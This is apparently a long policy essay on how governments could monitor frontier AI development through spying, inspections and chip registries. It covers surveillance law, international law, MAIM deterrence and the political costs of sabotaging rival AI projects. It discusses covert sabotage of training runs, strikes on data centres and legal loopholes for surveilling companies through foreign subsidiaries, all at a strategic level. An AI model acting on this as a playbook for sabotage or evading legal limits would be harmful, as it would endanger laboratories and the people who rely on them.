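An American company that owns a data centre in Malaysia is still a US person there. Until June 2026, Section 704 of FISA generally required a court order to target a US person abroad in a way that would need a warrant at home. Homeland Security News Wire's *FISA Section 702 Lapsed on Friday* (2026) notes that the protections for Americans abroad lapsed with Section 702. Section 704 orders lasted no more than 90 days, so the last ones should have run out by September.

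That leaves the older rule in Executive Order 12333, which requires the Attorney General to find probable cause that the operation targets a foreign power or its agent. An ordinary American AI company is neither, so spying on it should still be unlawful. But the decision now seems to rest with a member of the president's cabinet rather than a judge. The Fourth Amendment offers limited help, because courts have held that its warrant requirement doesn't apply to searches of Americans abroad, although those searches must still be reasonable.

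Many companies run foreign sites through local subsidiaries, which weakens the protection further. The Pentagon's intelligence rules, which bind the NSA, don't treat a company incorporated abroad as a US person, even if an American company wholly owns it. The NSA could also target a Chinese tenant at the site and collect the site operator's data in the process. The MUSCULAR taps on Google's and Yahoo's cables were similar, since the agencies were looking for foreigners' messages on American companies' equipment.

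**American laboratories in the United States.** Executive Order 12333 forbids intelligence agencies to collect foreign intelligence inside the country for the purpose of learning about Americans' domestic activities. It also bars the CIA from electronic surveillance there, except for training and defensive work. No agency may secretly place someone in an American organisation except under special procedures and for an essential lawful purpose. The FBI can get a FISA order to investigate a laboratory employee who spies for China, but the order wouldn't let it browse the laboratory's training logs to see how capable the next model is.

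Observation from outside is less restricted. In *Dow Chemical v. United States* (1986), the Supreme Court ruled that environmental officials didn't need a warrant to photograph a chemical plant from an aeroplane, but added that using satellites or other equipment unavailable to the public might require one. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Court ruled that pointing a heat camera at a house was a search. That ruling relied partly on the privacy of the home, so lawyers can disagree about whether the police would need a warrant to measure the heat from a data centre.

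Spy satellites face another obstacle, because the order's list of permitted information about Americans includes satellite pictures only if they aren't directed at specific US persons. But the list also includes publicly available information, so an agency could probably buy a commercial image of a data centre in Memphis that it would hesitate to take itself.

### Asking American companies for access

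The government can also ask American laboratories to show it their models, under a voluntary programme that President Trump set up by executive order on 2 June 2026. The NSA's director uses classified tests of models' hacking ability to decide which ones are "covered frontier models" (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

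Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes a clause under which nothing in that section of the order authorises "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". The clause limits what officials can do under the order, but Congress could still pass a licensing law. Ropes & Gray's *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) observes that the programme is voluntary in form but creates significant government machinery. If Congress wanted compulsory testing, the tests and some of the staff would already exist.

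The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in a panel discussion that the agency wants "access to all the models," according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. He didn't say which companies had agreed or whether any had provided an unreleased model. Access could mean anything from using a company's online service to running a copy on a government network. The White House has told developers that the testing programme won't cover open-weight models, which anyone can download.

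This is much better than spying for judging a finished model, for the same reasons that METR's evaluators had an advantage over a spy. But the programme begins shortly before a model's release, and its tests concern hacking. The government might not learn about a training run in progress, or about a model that a company used only for its own research. Covert monitoring could in principle reveal both, but monitoring an American laboratory this way would be illegal in almost every case.

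Voluntary access can also end suddenly. Parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 during a dispute between the company and the administration over export controls. A law could make access more dependable. A 2023 order by President Biden required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, about five months of computing on 10,000 H100s, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

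Compulsory inspections would be possible too. The Supreme Court has allowed inspections without an ordinary warrant in a few closely regulated industries, and in 2015 it listed only four: alcohol sales, gun dealing, mining and car scrapyards. AI might not be added to the list, but Congress could authorize inspections under warrants that are easier to get than criminal ones. The legal limits on monitoring American laboratories therefore apply mainly to secret monitoring.

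### Britain's rules on hacking

British law regulates hacking by the country's intelligence agencies more directly. The main statute, the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, calls hacking *equipment interference*. A minister must decide that a warrant is necessary for a purpose such as national security and that the intrusion is proportionate. A judicial commissioner, a current or former senior judge, must then approve the decision. In an urgent case the minister can issue the warrant first, but a commissioner must review it within three working days.

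The requirement applies to GCHQ staff who hack a foreign laboratory from an office in Cheltenham, because part of the conduct takes place in Britain. An NSA officer doing the same job from Maryland wouldn't need a judge's approval. A minister alone can authorise operations with no such connection to Britain under the Intelligence Services Act 1994.

At home the comparison is reversed, because Britain has no general rule that a domestic company must be tied to a foreign power before an agency can hack it. If a minister and a commissioner agreed that a London laboratory endangered national security and that a less intrusive method wouldn't work, they could authorise hacking its computers. They would have trouble explaining why nobody had asked the company first, so the proportionality test might protect a cooperative laboratory fairly well.

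People abroad may also have more rights against British agencies than against American ones. In *Wieder and Guarnieri v. the United Kingdom* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that the right to privacy covered two people living abroad whose messages British agencies might have intercepted in Britain. The court didn't decide whether that right also applies when an agency takes data from a computer in another country.

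### Whether international law forbids spying

An operation that is legal in the spy's own country can still be a crime in the target's country. Almost every country punishes foreign espionage, and a Malaysian technician who planted a device for the CIA could go to prison in Malaysia. International law, which governs what states owe each other, is much less clear.

No general treaty bans espionage in peacetime. Since nearly all states spy and few claim a right to be free from it, many lawyers conclude that international law doesn't prohibit spying as such. Others reply that a state may not exercise power in another's territory without consent, and that widespread lawbreaking doesn't change the law. Hacking sharpens the disagreement because a spy can enter a foreign computer without leaving home.

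The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017) is the best-known attempt to apply existing law to these operations. An international group of legal experts wrote it at the invitation of a NATO-backed research centre, and it isn't binding. The experts agreed that cyber espionage doesn't in itself violate international law, but that the method used might. Most thought copying data remotely was lawful however serious the loss, while a few thought a severe enough theft, such as one of nuclear launch codes, would be unlawful.

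They were stricter about physical presence and damage. Most thought that an agent who enters another country and plugs an infected USB stick into a computer there violates that country's sovereignty. An operation that breaks equipment would too. By this reasoning, an agency could lawfully read a laboratory's job records from abroad, but would break the law if it sent someone to tamper with a server, even to get the same records. It might also break the law if its remote software accidentally crashed the cluster.

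Governments are just as divided:

- **United Kingdom:** Its attorney general said in 2018 that he wasn't persuaded there was a specific rule against violating sovereignty in cyberspace, apart from the ban on intervening in another state's affairs.
- **United States:** The Pentagon's general counsel took a similar view in 2020, saying that state practice didn't support a general ban on cyber operations in another country without its consent.
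- **Canada:** In 2022 it said outright that cyber espionage doesn't breach territorial sovereignty.
- **France:** Its defence ministry said in 2019 that any unauthorised penetration of French systems by a state may be a breach of sovereignty.
- **African Union:** Its common position of 2024 treats unauthorised access by a state to computer systems in another country as unlawful, whether or not it does any harm.

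China's Global Initiative on Data Security (2020) calls on states to oppose mass surveillance of other countries, and on companies not to put back doors in their products. China's own hacking gives reason to doubt its sincerity, but Beijing could still cite the text against an American intrusion. Countries with strong intelligence agencies have an interest in a permissive rule, while those that are mostly targets would benefit from a strict one.

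A good purpose might not excuse an intrusion either. In 1946 British ships swept Albanian waters for mines without Albania's consent, partly to collect evidence that the mines had damaged two British warships. In the *Corfu Channel* case (1949), the International Court of Justice ruled that the sweep violated Albania's sovereignty, although it still considered the evidence. Similarly, if an overseer hacked a laboratory to prove that a country was breaking an AI agreement, the evidence might be considered, but the overseer could still have broken the law.

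Courts rarely hear cases about covert intrusions by states, because a state usually has to accept a court's authority before anyone can sue it there. The law still has a modest practical effect, because it lets the victim of an unlawful intrusion respond with countermeasures, which are acts that would otherwise break the victim's own obligations. The victim might, for example, suspend its part of an agreement to exchange data about AI training.

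### Whether arms control clauses could protect hacking

The states concerned could settle the question between themselves by agreement. The clauses on national technical means in SALT I (1972) and New START contain nearly the same three commitments. Each side will use these means in line with generally recognised principles of international law, won't interfere with the other side's means, and won't use concealment measures that impede verification.

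Neither treaty defines "national technical means". The vagueness suited both governments while spy satellites were officially secret, and President Carter did not publicly acknowledge American photo-reconnaissance satellites until 1978. Because the term is undefined, a lawyer could argue that it now includes software that reads a laboratory's files.

This argument has problems with all three commitments. States disagree about whether hacking follows recognised principles of international law. The promise not to interfere would be a bigger problem, because a laboratory could break the treaty by updating its software and removing spyware it didn't know existed. If encryption counted as concealment, the parties would have to give up much of the protection around their model weights.

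Arms control offers a closer precedent in *telemetry*, the measurements that a missile sends to the ground during a test flight. American listening posts collected Soviet telemetry from outside the Soviet Union. SALT II, signed in 1979 but never ratified, prohibited encrypting telemetry when doing so would impede verification. START I, signed in 1991, required the parties to exchange recordings of most telemetry. In these treaties the two sides agreed to leave certain signals readable, but neither had to give the other access to its computers.

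An AI treaty could use the same approach. It might forbid the parties to hide a data centre's cooling equipment under a false roof, or require them to broadcast the site's power readings unencrypted. The INF Treaty of 1987 required each side, on request, to open the roofs of some missile shelters within six hours so that satellites could photograph the inside. A similar rule could apply to data centres, though a photograph of the racks still wouldn't show what the chips were computing.

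Such promises would also be new for China, which was never a party to SALT I or New START. They are no longer in force between the United States and Russia, since New START expired in February 2026. China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, but it isn't yet in force. That treaty would let members use evidence from national technical means but require them to respect the sovereignty of states. During the negotiations, China wanted it to exclude espionage explicitly.

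## The political costs of spying and of acting on it

Spying can seriously harm the government that does it, even when that government's own law allows it. The target may retaliate, allies may stop cooperating, and leaders may act on a false report. Some strategists would accept these risks because they think spying could stop any one country from using AI to dominate the rest.

### Deterrence through spying and sabotage

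The best-known version of this argument is in *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). They expect *superintelligence*, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, to threaten the balance of power. If a country raced to build it alone, they argue, its rivals would sabotage the project, perhaps by quietly spoiling a training run or, at the extreme, by firing missiles at data centres. If every country expects this, none should dare to try. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers do not attack each other because each could destroy the other in return.

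MAIM needs much better intelligence than nuclear deterrence does. A nuclear power can wait until its radar shows missiles in flight. Under MAIM, a government has to act before its rival finishes the system, so it must know a good deal about what happens inside the rival's laboratories. The argument has five premises:

1. A country with a large enough lead in superintelligence could dominate the others, or could lose control of the system and endanger everyone.
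2. Rival governments understand this and would rather risk a conflict than accept it.
3. Their spies can recognise a dangerous project before it succeeds.
4. They can then disable it.
5. A country that expects sabotage will hold back, rather than hide its project or fight.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney groups similar claims into three and gives them probabilities of about 70%, 60% and 60%. Multiplying these gives a chance of about 25% that Chinese threats or attacks would delay American AI by at least six months. The figures are one researcher's guesses, and they assume that China can see into poorly secured American laboratories. American agencies would find Chinese military laboratories harder to watch, so the chance that American threats or attacks would cause a similar delay to Chinese AI is probably lower.

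Nobody knows whether a lead in superintelligence would bring dominance. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, point out that a rival might steal the leader's model, or keep nuclear weapons that the leader couldn't disable. RAND's Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and unevenly across fields. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that once AI systems do all the research themselves, a small lead could quickly become an overwhelming one. MAIM doesn't depend on settling this dispute, since governments only have to fear domination to want to prevent it. But according to Mazarr, neither Washington nor Beijing seems to think that way so far.

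Fear might not be enough to make countries attack, either. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. They think this could change if the rival's AI were clearly improving itself very fast. RAND's Burdette and Demelash, in *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, also consider war unlikely. They think a country would be more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on human-level AI than to prevent one. In that case the attacker would be the country in the lead, whereas MAIM assumes it would be a country that is behind.

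American strategists discuss such attacks. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* describes a paper by Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official. Stokes lists bombing as the last and most dangerous option, after sabotage and cyberattacks, although the headline makes the paper sound like a call for air strikes. Covert sabotage seems plausible between nuclear powers, and open strikes much less so.

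The claim that spies would recognise a dangerous project in time is weaker. In August 2025 Jason Ross Arnold gave several reasons to doubt it in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits. Chips and data centres are poor indicators of progress, as DeepSeek's R1 showed. American analysts might also see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake it for a bid for superintelligence. A breakthrough could come faster than agencies can collect and interpret evidence. At least a dozen American laboratories also work on frontier models, some at several sites, and there are more in allied countries.

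Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put months or years between fully automated AI research and superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues also hoped that the threat of sabotage would give states leverage to demand inspections rather than rely on espionage alone.

Even several months may be too little time if nobody can tell when they began. Hendrycks and Khoja would treat fully autonomous AI research as a red line, but laboratories are handing research over to AI gradually. Even METR's researchers, working inside Anthropic, could give only a wide range for how much the company's progress had sped up, and a spy would probably struggle to be that precise.

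The fear that drives MAIM also makes the spying it requires harder, because a government that believes superintelligence would bring dominance has a strong reason to hide its own project. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) sees a similar problem with agreements to declare large training runs in advance, which appeal to a country that fears falling behind but not to one that expects to keep its lead.

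High stakes can also make a government attack on thin evidence. Suppose it thinks that ignoring a real project would be 20 times as bad as sabotaging a harmless one, and that sabotage always works. If *p* is the probability that the project is real, attacking is the better bet whenever

20 × *p* > 1 − *p*, which means *p* > 1/21, or about 5%.

The analyst in the earlier invented example started with an estimate of 10%, which is high enough for this government to attack without hearing from any source. If a reliable source reported nothing, the estimate would fall to 4% and the government would not attack. But if the analyst knew that the target was suppressing true reports and planting false ones, silence would lower the estimate only to 9%, and the government would still attack.

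The claim that rivals could disable a project is partly right, since they could probably delay a large one but not stop it for good. On 1 March 2026 Iran targeted two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a drone damaged a third in Bahrain, according to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* (2026). The attacks caused regional outages. But three data centres are a small part of a superpower's AI industry, and Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Covert sabotage could focus on one training run, though outsiders still disagree about how much even Stuxnet achieved.

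There is even less support for the idea that a threatened country would hold back. Iskander Rehman and two RAND colleagues, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, argued that halting a programme leaves a country about as badly off as losing it to sabotage, so it might as well continue and hope to avoid sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even then, because the rival would have to spend heavily on protection and its refusal to negotiate would confirm its hostile intentions. In saying so, they concede that deterrence might fail. A country may also refuse inspections for reasons other than hostility, such as protecting unrelated military secrets.

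Their broader reply is that these dangers come from the race itself. They argue that agencies will spy on rival AI projects and prepare to disrupt them whatever anyone recommends, so governments should agree on warnings and limits. This is convincing about spying but less so about sabotage, because a declared policy of attacking would give each side more reason to expect an attack. Rehman and colleagues feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

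Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), accept that an all-out race would also raise the risk of escalation. But they expect deterrence to be temporary because, as chips and algorithms improve, projects will need fewer chips and become harder to find and sabotage.

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, while each learns as much as possible about the other's. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want to make the AI industry harder to disrupt. But Mazarr's suggestions include hiding and dispersing AI infrastructure, and if both countries did that, each would see less of the other's programme. Delaney notes that supporters of MAIM, by contrast, should oppose level 5 security so that rivals can still observe AI projects.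 The drawback is that this would also leave model weights exposed to thieves.

### Why monitoring looks like an attack

Arnold also objects that spying can itself provoke a conflict. A laboratory that finds an intruder often can't tell whether the intruder came to watch, to steal or to prepare sabotage.

Reading job records, stealing model weights and corrupting a training run can all begin with the same stolen password and the same search for the important machines. An intruder who wants to read the records may take over an administrator's account, which can usually cancel or alter jobs too. The intruder's aim may become clear only at the last step, and a good defender stops the operation before then without ever learning what the aim was.

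The American scholar Ben Buchanan calls this the *cybersecurity dilemma*. An article from the Council on Foreign Relations suggests that leaders will judge an intrusion by how far they trust the other country, how critical the network is and how threatening they find intrusions in general. An American intrusion into a leading Chinese laboratory, or the reverse, would look very threatening by those standards. Such suspicions are sometimes correct. *The Cybersecurity Dilemma*, an Ohio State University review of Buchanan's book, mentions the early intrusions that made Stuxnet possible.

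Spies can also do damage by accident. Buchanan told Defense One (2017) about a 2012 internet outage in Syria that, according to Edward Snowden, was caused by a failed espionage operation. If monitoring software crashed a training run, the laboratory would have good reason to call the crash sabotage.

MAIM makes the confusion worse. Hendrycks and colleagues' escalation ladder places espionage below the threshold of sabotage and the theft of weights above it. A target that discovers an intrusion early can't tell whether it is espionage or something above that threshold. A government that relied on the threat of sabotage would also want to keep its access ready for an attack, so the target would be right to worry.

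An agency can reduce the danger by choosing methods that can't do damage. Satellites and passive cable taps, for example, can't stop a training run. A promise not to sabotage anything would help less, because even if the target examined the software it had found and saw nothing harmful, the intruder could install something else later.

Open inspections don't remove the problem entirely. In early 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to check for secret underground nuclear tests, but the United States wanted seven. Daley notes that inspections offered both reassurance and a chance to spy. The two sides never agreed on a complete ban, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests. Still, a host can accompany inspectors and limit what they see, which it can't do with an intruder it doesn't know about.

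### Showing the evidence without losing the source

A government that wants other countries to act on its intelligence usually has to show them some of it. The more it shows, the more easily the target can work out where the information came from.

In October 1962 American U-2 spy planes photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba. The United States showed the pictures to allied leaders, and on 25 October its ambassador, Adlai Stevenson, displayed them at the United Nations Security Council. Publishing the pictures revealed little about how they were taken, because the Soviet Union had shot down a U-2 in 1960 and knew what the aircraft did. The Americans kept quiet about Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel whose stolen missile manuals had helped analysts interpret the photographs. The KGB had arrested him three days before Stevenson's presentation, and the Soviet Union executed him the following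 year.

Even photographic evidence depends on trust in its source. Eighteen months earlier, just before the Bay of Pigs invasion, Stevenson had shown the United Nations a picture of a bomber that supposedly belonged to Cuban defectors. The CIA had painted the aircraft to support that story and hadn't told him.

Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States and Britain released an unusual amount of intelligence. In December 2021 American officials said that Russia was planning an offensive with up to 175,000 troops. In January Britain said that Moscow was considering installing a pro-Russian leader in Kyiv, and named a politician it saw as a potential candidate. In February American officials said that Russia planned to film a fake Ukrainian attack.

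Anyone could see the troops in commercial satellite images, but outsiders couldn't check the plans because officials released their conclusions without the underlying evidence. When a reporter asked for proof of the planned film, the State Department's spokesman, Ned Price, replied that the claim came from intelligence the government had declassified. Many French and German officials saw the same troops and still doubted that Russia would invade, partly because they remembered Iraq in 2003. The warnings were right. They didn't stop the invasion, but they made it harder for Russia to blame Ukraine and probably helped the allies agree on sanctions quickly.

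An AI overseer would rarely have evidence as clear as the Cuban photographs. A picture of cooling towers shows only that a data centre exists. A page of job records would be more informative, but anyone could forge one, and the owner might learn from a genuine page which machine the spy was reading. The most convincing evidence would be a stolen copy of the model, which other governments could test, but handing it over would reveal the theft and spread the system that had caused concern.

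If the overseer publishes the evidence, it may lose its access just when it most needs to know how the laboratory responds. It could instead brief a few friendly agencies in secret, but that persuades fewer people. It could also tip off inspectors and let them find their own evidence, but inspectors need the host's permission.

### Spying on allies

In October 2013 the German magazine *Der Spiegel* reported that American intelligence had apparently monitored Chancellor Angela Merkel's mobile phone. Merkel rang President Obama to complain and said publicly that spying among friends was unacceptable. Obama promised in January 2014 not to monitor the leaders of close allies without a compelling national security purpose, but talks on a wider no-spying agreement failed. That summer the German government said it would drop the American company Verizon as a network supplier. It also told the CIA's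 senior officer in Berlin to leave, after German police arrested an intelligence employee on suspicion of selling secrets to the Americans.

The agencies kept working together, evidently because Germany valued the cooperation too much to end it over spying on Chancellor Merkel's phone. It later emerged that Germany's foreign intelligence service had helped the NSA look for European targets and had spied on allies itself. In 2021 the Danish broadcaster DR reported that Denmark's military intelligence service had let the NSA use Danish internet cables to spy on Merkel and other European politicians.

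An American overseer of AI would have a lot to lose by angering allies, because it would need their customs records and the help of the Dutch and Taiwanese companies that dominate parts of the chip supply chain. It might also need an allied agency to provide a recruit with the right access, as the Dutch reportedly did for Stuxnet. Yet a worldwide search for dangerous AI would have to include Google DeepMind in London and Mistral in Paris. The American government could ask Britain and France about these companies openly, and would probably learn more that way. Spying would make more sense if the United States suspected an allied government of hiding its own AI project, but exposure would do the most damage in that case.

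### Secret agencies as overseers

The agencies that would watch for dangerous AI also want to use it. The NSA wants access to every model and already relies on one of Anthropic's. If the agency found that a laboratory's model was exceptionally good at hacking, it might prefer to exploit that skill rather than warn anyone.

The NSA has faced a similar choice. It reportedly used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years before warning the company in early 2017. That April, the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, the NSA's tool for exploiting the flaw. In May, attackers used it to spread the WannaCry software, which infected more than 200,000 computers and disrupted British hospitals. The American and British governments later identified the attackers as North Korean.

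Secret access also tempts agencies to go beyond their original purpose. In the 1970s the Senate's Church Committee found that the NSA had obtained Americans' international telegrams for three decades, and that the CIA had opened letters and kept files on opponents of the Vietnam War. An agency with access to an AI company's systems might be able to read what millions of people tell the company's chatbot.

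Political leaders can misuse accurate findings or ignore them, as President Trump apparently did with the briefing about Alice Huang. Agencies can also mislead leaders. In August 1964, NSA reports of a second North Vietnamese attack on American ships in the Gulf of Tonkin helped President Johnson win authority from Congress to use force. The NSA historian Robert Hanyok later concluded that the attack never happened and that staff had left most of the relevant intercepts out of the main reports. The agency didn't release his study until 2005.

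Leaders might find intelligence on foreign AI just as convenient, and few people outside the government could check it. An alarming report about a Chinese laboratory could help a president who wants to spare American companies from regulation, and a reassuring one could help a president who wants a trade deal.

The best reply to these worries is that some secrecy is unavoidable and that courts and elected legislatures can supervise it. No agency can publish the name of its agent in a Chinese laboratory, and a government that gave up spying would know less about the dangers it faces. Legislators can question officials behind closed doors, inspectors general can read the files, and judges can refuse permission.

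This supervision has sometimes worked. In 2011 the secret American surveillance court ruled that part of the NSA's collection under Section 702 was unconstitutional because it took in tens of thousands of purely domestic messages a year, and the NSA changed its procedures. But the court had approved the programme for several years before the government told it about the messages. The judge, John Bates, wrote that this was the third time in less than three years that the government had disclosed a substantial misrepresentation about a major collection programme.

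Legislators also depend on what the agencies tell them. In March 2013 James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, told a Senate committee that the NSA did not knowingly collect data on millions of Americans. Senator Ron Wyden, who had asked the question, knew the answer was wrong but couldn't say so in public because the programme was secret. Snowden exposed the programme three months later, and in 2015 Congress ended the bulk collection of phone records. In 2014 the CIA's inspector general found that CIA employees had improperly accessed files of Senate staff who were investigating the agency.

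People with access to a secret report may not read it. Congressional aides told the Washington Post in 2004 that no more than six senators had read beyond the summary of the 2002 intelligence estimate on Iraq's weapons.

Supervising how agencies spy on AI would also take technical skill. A judge can decide whether an agency may read a laboratory's email, but would need expert help to tell whether the messages describe a dangerous model. Congress could hire AI specialists with security clearances. The government could also have a civilian body assess the intelligence collected, so that the agencies wouldn't be the only ones assessing a technology they want for themselves.

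These changes would protect Americans more than they would reassure anyone else. A laboratory in Shanghai can't take a complaint to a Senate committee, and no court or legislature independent of the Communist Party supervises China's Ministry of State Security.

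## How much weight covert access can bear

A government that accepts the political consequences of spying still has to decide how much its oversight should depend on covert access. That access could be the sole basis of a judgement, an alarm that sets off other checks, or a cross-check on what a laboratory declares. The government can tolerate more missed projects, false alarms and delay in some of these roles than in others.

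### What each role demands

No treaty sets such limits for AI, so the table gives invented ones for watching a single rival country. They assume that a hidden project lasts nine months, that the government needs the last three to respond, and that it wants to miss no more than one project in ten overall.

| Role | Tolerable misses | Tolerable false alarms | Tolerable delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sole basis | 1 hidden project in 10 | One in about 50 years | Six months |
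| Alarm | 1 in 4, if other checks find 60% by themselves | About as many as there are inspections, perhaps seven a year | Five months, if inspectors can arrive within one |
| Cross-check | 4 false declarations in 5 | 1 honest declaration in 10 | Several months |

When AI oversight relies on covert access alone, nothing else will catch what the spies miss, so they can miss no more than the whole system is allowed to miss. False alarms must also be extremely rare, because the government may respond to one by sabotaging a harmless laboratory.

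Covert access can be less reliable if it serves only as an alarm that prompts inspections. If inspections and chip records found 60% of hidden projects without help from spies, and spies missed a quarter of the rest, 10% of all hidden projects would go undetected. Each false alarm uses up an inspection. The alarm also has to come early enough for inspectors to reach the site. Getting inspectors to Kumchang-ri in North Korea took about nine months, which is as long as the whole project in this example.

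A cross-check can miss most individual lies and still be useful, because a dishonest laboratory has to keep lying. If each false quarterly declaration had a 20% chance of exposure, the chance of catching at least one in two years would be 83%. This assumes that each check has an independent chance of success, which wouldn't be true of a badly placed spy, who could miss every lie for the same reason. A false alarm usually leads only to a question, and the answer can wait because the site will still be there.

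### Adding up several methods

Suppose an agency looks for hidden projects using satellites, network intrusion and human sources, which have a 50%, 40% and 30% chance, respectively, of finding a given project within a year. These figures are invented, since nobody outside the agencies knows the real ones. If the methods fail for unrelated reasons, the chance that all three miss a project is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.21, so together they find 79% of hidden projects.

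In practice, one careful opponent can defeat several methods at once. A ministry might put its cluster in an old factory, keep it off every outside network and employ only people it has vetted. If skilled concealment defeats all three methods in a fifth of cases, the agency finds 0.8 × 79%, or about 63%, of hidden clusters. Even with unlimited time, it could find at most 80%.

A project may also finish before anyone finds it. If a method has a 50% chance of finding a project within a year, and its detection rate is constant, its chance of finding a nine-month project before the project ends is 1 − 0.5^0.75, or about 41%. The table repeats the calculation for other project lengths.

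| Length of project | One method (50% a year) | All three methods | All three, if concealment defeats them in a fifth of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 16% | 32% | 26% |
| 9 months | 41% | 69% | 55% |
| 1 year | 50% | 79% | 63% |
| 2 years | 75% | 96% | 76% |

An agency has more time to find a project that needs a new building. If a nine-month project followed 20 months of construction, as at Horinger, the agency would have 29 months to find it with the single method, and an 81% chance of doing so. It would not have the extra 20 months if the project used an existing building.

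These methods are far too weak to be the sole basis of oversight. If projects were skillfully concealed, the methods would find 43% of them in the first six months, but the government needs to find 90%.

False alarms are a further problem. Suppose the country has 100 innocent sites that could pass for a secret laboratory, and each of the three methods wrongly flags 2% of them a year. A government that acted on any single report would get about six false alarms a year. If it waited for two methods to agree, it would get about one every eight years, but would find only 35% of real projects within a year, even without skilled concealment. If it waited for all three, it would find only 6%. A government with inspectors can check every report, but one that has only spies must either accuse innocent laboratories or miss most real projects.

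The three methods would do better as an alarm, but they would still find only about 38% of projects in the first five months. To keep total misses to one in ten, the other checks would have to find about 84% of projects by themselves, assuming that they and the three methods fail for unrelated reasons.

### What verification proposals ask of intelligence

Researchers who design verification systems disagree about how much to rely on intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues make national intelligence one of six layers of verification, each of which could in principle be enough on its own. The others are security features inside AI chips, devices that tap the traffic between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff.

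The three technical layers need years of development, and until then cheats could probably get round them. Whistleblowers, interviews and spies are available at short notice, so an agreement might have to rely mainly on them at first. Spies could also protect the technical layers. For example, a state that wanted to slip a doctored chip design into production would need accomplices at the chipmaker, and one of them might reveal the plan.

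Six layers offer less protection than six independent ones would, because a small, loyal and closely watched team could defeat whistleblower programmes, interviews and human intelligence all at once. The papers on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Gemini list between 287 and 1,254 contributors each, but a secret project that used AI for much of the research could manage with far fewer people.

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues propose using intelligence more narrowly, to check that a country's declarations are correct and complete. They accept that hacking and other spying can reveal a lot, but think these methods are "unlikely to be sufficient" for reliable, continuing access to everything a rival's data centres compute. They would rely mainly on equipment that both sides have inspected. The invented figures above support this narrower use, although much better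 access might justify a broader one.

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues relies heavily on intelligence at the start to help locate existing AI chips. The chips would then go into monitored facilities where inspectors had continuing physical access. After that, intelligence agencies would mainly have to look for chips the first search had missed.

The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval for those above 10²², but it allows up to 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Running at 40% of their peak, 16 H100s would take about two and a half years to reach the higher threshold but only nine days to reach the lower one, so somebody could use unmonitored chips for a run that requires approval.

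### Counting chips instead of hunting for buildings

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart argue that an overseer should focus on tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres. The figures in their November 2024 paper are old, but they give three reasons that still apply.

The main problem is that a government could split a large training run among small sites. A site with 5,000 H100s needs about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes use, and hundreds of existing data centres could supply that. Even if splitting a run made it 30% more expensive, a determined government could afford it.

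Chips are also closer than data centres are to what an AI agreement would regulate. When Scher and Thiergart wrote, non-AI work used more than 80% of data centres' electricity, so inspectors who had to visit every medium-sized data centre would waste most of their time. They would also ask to enter buildings that house governments' classified networks.

Finally, fewer than 20 factories made the chips. Counting chips as they leave a factory is much easier than looking for them years later in a country with a million large buildings. This is probably the best of the three reasons, though counting chips at factories in China depends on Beijing's consent or on spies.

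Anyone setting up a chip registry would still have to find a large stock of existing chips. The world probably had about 33 million H100-equivalents by mid-2026. A registry that covered 99% of them would leave out 330,000, enough for three hidden clusters of 100,000. Smuggled chips and chips that a defence ministry had deliberately held back would be among the most likely to be missing. These are the chips that a secret project would use, so the registry and the spies could easily miss the same projects. Scher and Thiergart recommend watching data centre construction as well.

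The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, objects to the whole approach. It argues that arms control works by counting and capping weapons, while AI is a general-purpose capability and countries compete over its inputs, such as compute, factories, talent and energy. This is a good argument against expecting a treaty to cap what models can do, but a weaker one against a chip registry, because chips are one of those inputs and inspectors can count them. Still, a chip count is only a limited guide to capability, as DeepSeek's R1 demonstrated.

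### What inspections and monitoring devices add

Inspectors can count the chips in a building, install cameras and come back to see whether anything has moved. Monitoring devices can help show what the chips are doing. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes devices that tap the network and commit the operator to a record of its traffic, so that nobody can change it later without being detected. Checkers would then examine a random sample in an air-gapped facility to help protect the company's secrets.

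If 1% of a site's records came from forbidden work, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them 95% of the time. The checkers would still have to recognise it, but they would know how likely they were to see the evidence, which a spy almost never does.

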